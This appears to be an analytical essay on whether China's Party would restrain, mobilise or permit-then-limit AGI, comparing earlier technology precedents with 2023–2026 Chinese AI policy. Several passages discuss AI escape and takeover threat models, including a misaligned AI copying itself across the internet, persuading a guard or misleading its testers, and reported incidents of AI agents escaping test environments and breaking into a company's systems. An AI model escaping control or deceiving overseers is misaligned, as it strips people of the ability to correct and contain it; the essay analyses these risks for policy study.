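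Zhang thinks the pattern is older than Xi and extends beyond technology, although the concentration of power under him may have made the swings larger. In Sinica's *The Platform State*, recorded in 2026, she and the management scholar Alex Yang add that the government has partly remedied the problem by setting the rules for an industry and letting private companies compete, which reduces how much officials need to know in advance. They also describe overshooting as a deliberate way to steer an industry, so some swings may be intentional.

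### Costly cases that are easier to forget

The type of technology best explains which method the Party chose, while leaders and political campaigns better explain whether an arrangement lasted. But both conclusions depend on the cases in the table, most of which are famous because the technology succeeded.

Suppose the Party had pursued twenty technologies with people it distrusted, and ten had succeeded. If historians wrote about eight of the successes and two of the failures, readers would put the success rate at 80% when it was really 50%. Nobody has a complete list of the Party's attempts, so the actual rate is unknown. Three cases with heavy losses help offset the bias toward successes.

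The Great Leap Forward disrupted research across the country, including the missile programme. Its best-known scientific success was the synthesis of insulin. Several hundred people joined that project in its early years, but a smaller professional team kept it going afterwards. Three institutions formally joined forces in 1963 and finished the work in 1965, in a calmer period, although the success is often credited to the mass enthusiasm of 1958. *A Revolutionary Across Art and Science* (2026), a collection of essays, takes a more favourable view of mass science. It acknowledges the disaster but describes worthwhile experiments by ordinary people in fields such as fisheries and pharmaceuticals, with varying success.

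The closure of the universities did more lasting damage. They admitted almost no students from 1966 to 1969, and only limited numbers for several years afterwards. *The Scarring Effects of College Education Deprivation during China's Cultural Revolution* compares people on either side of the age cut-off for losing the chance to attend. About 30 years later, those who had lost it worked less, earned less and owned less, although many had tried to catch up on their education.

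*Education and Innovation* examines whether missing college during the Cultural Revolution later affected companies, using the fact that people who turned 18 in that period were much less likely to attend. According to NBER's *Disruptions in Education Stunt Innovation in the Long Term*, the study covers companies listed in China from 2008 to 2016 and finds that the lost schooling reduced innovation. One likely reason is that chief executives with degrees put more value on research. The study includes only people who reached the top of a large company, so it gives no direct evidence about those who might have become scientists. China tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1967, while its universities were admitting almost nobody, so a list of precedents that includes only the bomb would give a misleadingly good impression of Chinese science that year.

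The ban on game consoles did much less harm. Officials introduced it in 2000 to protect young people from the supposed effects of video games. In 2014 the government relaxed it only in Shanghai's free-trade zone, though many accounts say the ban ended that year. Fortune (2015) reports that the government lifted it nationwide in July 2015.

The ban did not achieve its purpose. Niko Partners' *China's console ban is lifted* (2014) estimates that traders illegally sold at least 1.2 million consoles a year, while online PC games boomed. Console games still made up only about 2% of game revenue in 2025, or 8.4 billion yuan out of 350.8 billion, according to Liu's *China's Domestic Game Revenue, User Base Hit New Records This Year* (2025), though the console figure may include hardware. An article in Game Developer attributes the small console market to the price of the machines rather than the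 ban, which is plausible given how easily people could buy smuggled ones.

Adding these three cases makes the list less one-sided, but it is still not a fair sample, because someone who wanted to show that control ruins technology might well have picked the same three.

### Six linked cases

The table has six features that might explain the outcomes, but only six cases. Even if each feature had just two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the cases cover at most six. Several explanations can therefore fit all six cases equally well, with no cases left to test them on.

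The cases are also connected. The Academy, whose senior scientists Mao spared in 1957, did research for the weapons programmes, and veterans of those programmes later proposed 863. Weibo grew in a market where officials had blocked Twitter. The internet office that disciplined Weibo's stars later signed the cryptocurrency ban under a new name, the Cyberspace Administration.

These connections weaken the evidence. The chance that six fair coins all land heads is one in 64, but it rises to one in eight if the coins are glued together in pairs, facing the same way, because there are then only three independent tosses. Similarly, six connected cases that pointed the same way would be weaker evidence than six independent ones, and these six do not all point the same way.

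Officials can also learn from earlier cases. Those who had watched Weibo grow for four years before the crackdown may have been quicker to cut Bitcoin's links to the banks. A rule that described the Party's behaviour in 2009 could have been out of date by 2013.

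## Three arguments from the precedents to AGI

People have drawn three forecasts about AGI from the Party's past. The restraint argument is that the Party will not build a machine it may be unable to command. The mobilisation argument is that it will accept that danger, as it accepted the sacrifices needed to build the bomb, once its leaders believe that AGI will determine national power. The third argument, permission with later limits, is that companies will develop the technology and officials will restrict access, release or use when they see a threat.

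### Restraint

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, is the best-known advocate of the restraint argument. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in developing advanced AI. In late 2024 he told CNBC, in an interview reprinted in Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act*, that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". He said much the same of every government in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). With the reasons he gives in his essay *The Hopium Wars*, the argument has five premises:

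1. Researchers will learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including the one whose country built it.
3. The Party's leaders care more about keeping power than about anything AGI could give them.
4. They will recognise the danger before anyone in China builds such a machine.
5. They can stop the companies and laboratories that could build it.

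If all five hold, the Party will not let anyone in China build AGI until researchers know how to control it. China would still have plenty of AI. Tegmark wants governments to push ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals, and to hold back AGI as regulators hold back unapproved drugs.

Experts disagree about the first premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But a forecast about China depends more on what people there believe. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories expect to rely on American work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leaders who shared that expectation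 would see little reason to wait.

The third premise is weaker than it looks because Tegmark leaves out the United States. The Party could also lose power by falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

For the fourth premise, Tegmark relies on a story he heard from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Musk told Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. Some of them had apparently not thought of this, and Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. Musk has given a similar account, and in Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple* he says the warning "did resonate".

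The dates do not support the suggestion that Musk prompted the rules. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the draft rules on chatbots to April 2023, and Musk visited China at the end of May. The draft was also mainly about online content, not machines that escape control.

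An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is better evidence that the leaders see the danger. In November 2026 it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a blog post by jacquesthibs, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than the leaders'. The Party's leaders may well come to accept Tegmark's fourth premise without drawing his conclusion.

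The fifth premise requires officials to know what to stop. A company could reach AGI by gradually improving the models it already sells, with no obvious point at which a regulator should step in.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. The internet is strong evidence against the idea that the Party gives up a technology because citizens might misuse it, but weaker evidence against Tegmark's argument, because he worries more about the AI itself than about its users. The Party kept the internet by controlling companies and users, which would not help much with an AI system that its own operators could not control.

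### Mobilisation

The mobilisation argument takes the bomb as its model:

1. The leaders become convinced that AGI will decide national power, and that a rival may get it first.
2. When they have believed this about a technology before, they have accepted very high costs and risks to get it.
3. They would regard the danger of losing control of AGI as another such risk, and as a smaller one than defeat.
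4. China can bring together the researchers, chips and electricity it needs.

The older South China Morning Post column *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* comes close to this view, arguing that Beijing must compete for superintelligence "even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control". Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk makes a similar argument, writing that if Beijing truly believes AI will shape national power as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, it is probably already tempted to use its old playbook.

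In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the logic of a race as a game between two rivals, then dispute that logic. The table gives China's payoffs if the rivals are China and the United States. The numbers only rank the outcomes from worst to best.

| | Pro-racing version: US holds back | Pro-racing version: US races | Revised version: US holds back | Revised version: US races |
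|---|---|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| China races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the pro-racing version, China does better by racing whatever the United States does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the United States races. The same is true for the United States, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoffs for racing, because a race is dangerous and the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. China now does no better by racing if the United States holds back, but it still never does worse, so Chinese leaders who doubted American promises to hold back might race. If Tegmark is right that an uncontrolled AGI ruins the winner too, the payoff for winning should be no higher than 0.

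China's leaders probably do not accept the first premise. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology they care about most, but that Xi sees it as something that helps many industries rather than a step towards AGI. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to dominate every other country), and says specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept. Company founders seem more convinced than officials. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, appeared devoted to building AGI.

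Even founders who want AGI may not expect it to arrive suddenly. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. People in Silicon Valley more often imagine it emerging rapidly, as software improves itself. A slow arrival would give the Party less reason for a crash programme.

The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest part of the argument. The bomb program mostly harmed people outside the leadership, such as herders and soldiers. It also put the leaders in some danger, since an enemy might have attacked before the bomb was ready, but an uncontrolled AGI would threaten them more directly because it could seize power itself.

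The fourth premise is uncertain as well. Thompson notes that China is significantly behind the United States in computing power and data centres. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state to keep up with the AI frontier. Most leading AI researchers work for companies, whereas the state employed its physicists directly.

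As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they did not think China was obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. But such an effort could be hidden from the public. Mao approved the bomb at a closed meeting in January 1955, and an outsider reading the newspapers that spring would not have learned of the weapons programme.

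### Permission with later limits

Schaefer's own forecast is that China will try to dominate AGI while building a system of rules that limits what AGI may do at home. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) points to a similar sequence in the case of Ant Group, which regulators allowed to grow and then forced to restructure. The reasoning behind such forecasts has four premises:

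1. The leaders expect large gains from AI, but cannot tell in advance which systems or uses will threaten them.
2. They therefore let companies develop it, with rules against the threats they already know.
3. When a new threat appears, officials notice it and can limit access, release or use without stopping development.
4. They do this before the damage becomes irreversible.

Recent official language fits this view. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), state security minister Chen Yixin wants a comprehensive risk control system so that AI develops in a "healthy and orderly" way, but he does not want the technology stopped.

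One objection is that the early rules in the second premise may hold companies back. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) calls the Party's own controls the biggest obstacles to its success in AI, citing restrictions on moving data across borders and the requirement that AI output reflect "core socialist values". But it adds that the Party chooses to impose these controls and is free to loosen them. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, takes the approval of Baidu's chatbot and ten other models in August 2023 as a sign that censorship was not an insurmountable obstacle.

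Officials may also fail to notice a new threat. Lily, another ChinaTalk writer, points out that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government has a stake in the AI industry. A founder who hopes to sell shares has little reason to tell the Cyberspace Administration that the company's new model frightens its engineers. The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a similar flow of flattering information before the 2020 crackdown.

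The fourth premise is the most likely to fail. The Party took about four years to discipline Weibo and eight to ban cryptocurrency completely, and it could take that long because neither technology resisted. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it reached superintelligence, since after that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running. If AI also speeds up its own development, officials may have far less time to act than they had with Weibo.

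The permission argument also fits the past partly because it is flexible, since almost any government allows some development and restricts some uses. It is useful as a forecast only if it means that the Party will limit access, release and use but not the training of more capable models.

### How AGI differs from the earlier technologies

All three arguments rely on analogies. The table compares AGI with the technologies that supply most of them.

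| | Atomic bomb | Internet and Weibo | Cryptocurrency | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did China know that it would work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for certain |
| Who builds or runs it? | The state | Mostly licensed companies | Anyone who joins the network | Mostly private companies |
| Who uses it? | A few commanders | The public | The public | Potentially everyone |
| Can it act against instructions? | No | No | No | Possibly |
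| Can it strengthen the Party's control at home? | Very little | Yes | Very little | Probably a great deal |

By 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested atomic bombs, so Mao knew that a large enough effort would probably succeed. People still disagree about what would qualify as AGI, and a few writers say it has already arrived. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rival governments could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This uncertainty makes an early mobilisation less likely. If an American company built an undisputed AGI, however, China would again be a latecomer that knew the technology could be built, and the comparison with the bomb would be much closer.

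The bomb also had no customers. China could build it in secret without affecting farms or shops, and deciding not to build it would not have hurt the economy. AI, by contrast, is already part of ordinary business. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by the middle of 2026, according to Cowhig, and the state wants to spread AI through manufacturing, agriculture, services and research. A ban on AGI would therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden versions of the same technology. The Party made such a distinction for digital money, but few people depended on bitcoin, whereas companies will want each improvement in their AI models, including the last one before AGI.

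Unlike the earlier technologies, AI systems sometimes do things their operators did not tell them to do. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers around a British government test environment. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither incident comes close to a machine taking over a state, but the risk in the first premise of the restraint argument is no longer purely theoretical. Nothing in the Party's experience with physicists or bloggers shows how it would respond to that risk.

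AGI could also help the Party keep control. It could read every complaint, watch every camera and audit every local official, work that now takes large numbers of people who may be lazy, corrupt or sympathetic to those they watch. Leaders who want control above all would therefore have a reason to build AGI as well as a reason to fear it, which makes restraint less likely.

But a perfectly obedient AGI would create another problem, which is who gives it orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a small group or a single person could use an obedient AGI to take power. Rival factions fought over the missile ministry in 1967, but controlling it did not bring control of the country. An AGI might give whoever controlled it that power, so Xi would have good reason to worry about who in the army or the security ministry could command one.

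### A sealed laboratory and a universal assistant

Two imagined cases help to separate the political fear from the technical one.

Suppose a ministry proposes to build an AGI in a guarded compound with no outside connection. Only politically vetted staff could use the system or know that it exists. This would remove almost everything the Party disliked about Weibo and bitcoin, since strangers could not use the system to organise or move money. If the leaders still refused, they would probably be afraid of the AGI itself or doubt that it was worth the money. If they approved the project, that would support the mobilisation argument.

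The precedent for such a compound is Plant 221, where guards, passes and mail censors protected secrets from people. These measures would be less useful against an AGI that could persuade a guard or mislead the engineers who tested it. Secrecy could also make an accident more likely, because few outsiders could look for faults and staff who had staked their careers on the project might not want to report them.

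Suppose a company offers everyone in China an AGI assistant that always does what its makers intend. It can teach a child, run a small factory or prepare a lawsuit. The technical danger is gone, but the political danger, which Chen put first on his list of AI risks, is at its greatest.

The Party would probably treat the assistant as it treated the internet, by licensing the company, making it liable for the assistant's answers and requiring users to register under their real names. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star that Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection, while California requires companies to plan for an AI that exceeds human control. Chinese researchers already measure how well companies follow the political rules. The Strategist describes a Fudan University test on which a model from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, gave the most ideologically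 correct answers.

But an assistant would be harder to filter than a search engine was. A censor can remove the word "strike", but an assistant that can organise a factory's shifts can also help workers plan a strike without them or the assistant using a forbidden word. The company would also have a record of what every user asked for. Officials could use it to detect unrest even earlier than they did with Weibo, which would give them a strong reason to keep the assistant running. Permission with later limits fits this case best.

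### A model that finds serious software flaws

The third case is close enough to reality that ChinaTalk put odds on it in July 2026. Its writers imagined that the Chinese company Z.ai had built GLM 6, a model as good at finding unknown software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Z.ai normally publishes its models' weights, the learned parameters that anyone with enough computing power can run. Once people have copied the weights of GLM 6, neither the company nor the Party can take them back. The writers described three possible outcomes:

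- **Open release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Businesses around the world adopt it, and cyberattacks increase, including on Chinese companies. Beijing accepts the damage but introduces stricter licensing that checks later models for hacking ability as well as for political content.
- **Staged access.** Ministries and large state companies use the model first to repair their own systems, while the state security ministry looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants the blame for releasing it. Trusted companies get access after a couple of months, other Chinese firms after several more, and the public gets a weakened version.
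- **Secrecy.** The state takes the full model for its own use, including defence, and Z.ai gives the public a weakened one. Other companies sign over computing power to Z.ai. China uses the model against poorly defended countries.

The four writers disagreed about the odds.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
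| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider argues that the benefits of open release, such as goodwill abroad, are spread across many parties, while the harm would fall on a security apparatus that does not want to share hacking tools. He also notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep models closed to make money. Aqib became more confident in open release after Moonshot published Kimi K3 without visible fuss. Lily thinks secrecy is least likely because private companies have already built such good models that the Party may doubt the state could do better.

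Zhang is the only one of the four who thinks secrecy is most likely, and she bases her view partly on the weapons programmes. China kept "Two Bombs, One Satellite" highly classified in its early years, and some researchers could not speak about their work until decades later. She also cites the Third Front, Mao's programme of hidden industrial cities in the remote west. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, and many companies are buying chips at once, so a secret project's purchases would be harder to notice.

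The precedent shows that the Party can keep a large technical project secret for years. It fits GLM 6 less well, because the state ran the bomb programme from the start, whereas Z.ai is a company that has investors and customers and regularly publishes its work. Officials would have to hide something outsiders already expected. Zhang's scenario allows for this by having them partly absorb the company, which the Party did not need to do with Plant 221. Her forecast is also hard to check, since she expects outsiders would never find out.

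Open release and staged access are both forms of permission with later limits, and the writers gave them a combined probability of 77.5% on average. Secrecy is closer to mobilisation. None of the scenarios has the Party refusing to let anyone build the model, but the writers started with a model that already existed, so this is not evidence against restraint. GLM 6 is also a dangerous tool rather than an AGI, so these odds are weak evidence about a system that might resist its owners.

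### What each argument predicts

The three arguments do predict different things that outsiders could look for.

| Argument | Signs that would support it | Signs that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Limits on training itself, which also bind state and army laboratories; an official definition of the systems that nobody may build; inspections of large data centres | The leaders describe the danger in detail, but the largest training runs continue |
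| Mobilisation | A commission of top leaders with power over ministries and companies; companies handing over chips and staff; leading researchers who stop publishing or travelling; a large rise in state money for general AI systems | Rival companies keep competing for scarce chips, and their researchers keep changing jobs and publishing |
| Permission with later limits | Companies keep training more capable models; new rules follow incidents and cover overseas access, release or particular uses; fines and licences are more common than closures | Officials stop a training run before it has done any harm, or leave a model freely available after it has caused serious damage |

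Some of the most visible signs are ambiguous. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted open weights and the free movement of researchers as evidence that no race had begun. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, that could mean the state had started to mobilise, that regulators feared hackers, or that the companies wanted to charge for access. Limits on researchers' travel are just as hard to interpret.

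Outsiders would learn more from limits on training, especially if they applied to the army, because a government that feared only its citizens would have no reason to restrict its own sealed laboratories. Pooled computing power would be the best sign of mobilisation, since companies do not normally give scarce chips to a competitor unless forced to. The Party could keep either secret, at least for a time. New rules for companies are much easier to see because the companies have to know them, so outsiders will probably find more evidence for permission with later limits than for the other two arguments, even if the Party is doing more than that.

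## Chinese AI policy since 2023 set against the precedents

### The generative AI rules of 2023

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, so officials acted far faster than they had with Weibo. They could also build on China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2022 rules on synthetic media. Carnegie Endowment (2023) groups the draft with these earlier rules and sees information control as a central goal.

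Six other bodies, including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, co-signed the final version in July. It required much less of companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Output | Had to be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
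| Forbidden output | Companies had to retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Security review before launch | All public services | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Required | Left to other laws |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Left mainly to other laws |

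Both versions required output to reflect "core socialist values". But no company could have guaranteed true and accurate output, because chatbots regularly invent facts. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies had shaped the earlier rules. Similar people probably helped soften these rules.

The exemption matters most for AGI. Under these rules, a laboratory could train a model of any size, and a bank could use one internally, without asking the Cyberspace Administration. In 1957 the Party had exempted valued people from a campaign, whereas in 2023 it exempted an activity, whoever carried it out. The 2023 exemption makes sense if officials mainly feared what the public would read or organise, but less sense if they feared the model itself, since an AI could escape human control from inside a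 laboratory without being released to the public.

Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. The wait is good evidence that Beijing filters what reaches the public. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate on China and AGI treats it as a sign that Beijing will slow AI down for the sake of stability, but it is weak evidence for that because Baidu could keep training the model and testing it with invited users.

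### The dispute over a state AGI effort

ChinaTalk published that debate in April 2025 and concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, because China had no concentrated national push for AGI. Six months later Matthew Johnson argued in the Jamestown Foundation brief that AGI had become a top priority of state planning.

Johnson relies mainly on policy documents. The national AI plan of 2017 already listed theory for general AI models among its research aims. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, headed by Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore new paths to AGI, and Anhui and Shanghai later started their own programmes. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set 2027, 2030 and 2035 goals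 for spreading AI through the economy. Johnson thinks the state sees this spread and the pursuit of AGI as supporting each other, so the plan's focus on the economy does not show that the state is indifferent to AGI.

ChinaTalk's sceptic looked at money and chips instead. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spread only about $300 million across dozens of small projects. When the industry ministry funded work on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, it wanted data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small data centres, many of which were underused. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, but the money was to cover everything from chips to robots and new materials.

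The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Johnson asks what the state wants and ChinaTalk asks whether it has concentrated resources as it did for the bomb. Johnson also reads some of the documents generously. He takes the Alibaba chief executive's statement that AGI is certain as a sign of what the Party-state believes, although company heads also say such things to impress investors. He treats an industry ministry text on "general large models" as being about AGI, when the term may only mean models that handle many tasks.

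Some later events support Johnson's view. The 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and state security minister Chen Yixin has called for nationwide mobilisation. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Wency Chen, South China Morning Post, 2026) describes the state's growing role in financing start-ups. One state fund for AI has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). On 19 October an industry ministry official said the fund had already backed a group of good projects, but he did not name the projects or the sums, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (战投观察, 2026), a comparison of three state funds.

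The evidence on resources still supports ChinaTalk's view. The whole fund is smaller than the $15 billion that DeepSeek reportedly raised in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led an earlier funding round himself, which helped him keep control. In May Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power. China's largest technology companies together invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, while the four largest American ones invested at least $350 billion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that such constraints and Beijing's policies have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

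In 2025 ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone. The tone has changed, but outsiders have not seen resources being centralised. Johnson's claim that the state wants AGI looks somewhat stronger than when he made it, but there is still no good evidence of a crash programme.

### Xi's speech and Kimi K3

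In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He praised openness and open-source AI, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. Aqib Zakaria suggests in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Chinese officials think of AI much as they think of the internet, as something to spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. Americans, by contrast, often see openness and safety as conflicting.

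ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about why Xi praised openness. Jordan Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, where he promised open trade shortly before China began putting economic pressure on South Korea. Lily Ottinger thought Xi wanted to reassure researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma. Zakaria suspected Xi was warning companies not to close their models. Xi ended with a line from a Chinese policy debate of 81 BC, officially translated as "a man of wisdom adapts to changes", which would suit a leader who wanted to stay free to change policy.

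Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day early. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why the Party might welcome the release. China is short of computing power, but developers abroad will improve an open model for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Ministries, banks and the army can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. The Party gives up control over who uses the model but becomes less dependent on foreign companies.

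An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changes little, because few people have the computers to run them. Zakaria estimated that running K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, would take equipment worth a couple of million dollars. A criminal gang could still afford that, though a lone hacker could not.

Outsiders saw no sign that officials checked whether K3 could help hackers. Irene Zhang thinks the Cyberspace Administration is in close contact with the laboratories and probably knows more than its formal procedures suggest. So officials may have approved the release after examining the model, or may not have examined it at all.

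### The export rules of October

The commerce ministry was considering restrictions on AI while Xi was praising openness. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes a month of meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. They were also deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

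The result was milder than the talks had suggested. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They took comments until 15 November. Companies had to immediately start registering exports of the listed technologies.

In the article *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, 荣 (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and powerful agents built for defence or core government work. It would restrict exports of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence.

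But the exceptions are wide, according to the ministry's explanation in Xinhua. Suppose Moonshot had finished a new model with three trillion parameters:

- It could publish the weights under a nearly automatic licence.
- It could sell a German company access over the internet without an export licence, because the model would stay on Moonshot's computers.
- It would need a licence to install an unpublished copy on the German company's own servers.
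- Once the weights were public, the rules would no longer cover them.

The draft therefore treats closed models more strictly than open ones. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. The draft exempts the published versions of the first two but not ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu kept it closed. If the government mainly feared foreigners using its best models, it would have treated open models more strictly.

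The rules make more sense as a way to keep companies and their technology in Chinese hands. Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The state planner blocked the deal in April 2026, and 荣 credits the case with pushing the new controls forward. The interim rules require companies to register sales of listed technology and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The ownership rules for internet companies had a similar result.

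The commerce ministry's spokesperson also said the export controls would help keep AI under human control. The controls might keep a hacking tool away from foreign criminals, but they cannot make a model follow its operators' instructions.

The first registrations went quickly. Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open-source models and license their technology abroad (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The account had an obvious interest in making the process look easy.

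### The models released since July

Two releases soon tested the new policy. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that by 22 October anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The next day Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its score on an independent index as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the leading American ones.

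Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, well above the draft's threshold. Moonshot still published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Either officials gave Moonshot the easy licence the draft promised, or they did not try to stop the release.

According to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot reduced the hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Moonshot had reason to be careful because K3 had got past the barriers around a British test environment in August, but it may also have been responding to the draft or to a private request. Moonshot sold both Kimi models for nearly two weeks before releasing their weights. This gave officials time to test the models while Moonshot could still withdraw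 them, though Moonshot may simply have wanted to earn money first.

These releases only partly test the odds that ChinaTalk's writers gave in July. The writers were forecasting what would happen to a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, and Moonshot had deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. So far, Chinese companies have released their models openly, while taking some precautions of their own.

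### Traces of the older arrangements

Of the older arrangements, filtering is the most clearly visible in current policy. Companies can grow rich from chatbots offered to the public, but the chatbots must go through security review and avoid forbidden subjects. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes further rules from July 2026 on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some large platforms suspended their human-like role-play characters pending review. As with censorship on the early internet, these companies acted before anyone had shown that the feature broke the rules.

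Officials also delegate some decisions. They set broad goals, and companies choose their own research methods, much as the experts in the 863 Program did. But the state selected and paid those experts, whereas Liang and other founders answer mainly to investors and customers, so the Party has less direct influence over what they try to build.

Substitution and delayed control fit less well. American companies such as OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and licensed Chinese chatbots have taken their place. But the Party has not banned open models the way it banned cryptocurrency, and it even encourages companies to publish weights. Officials regulated public chatbots without waiting for a political shock. They have been slower to act on dangerous capabilities, where the sequence looks more like Weibo's.

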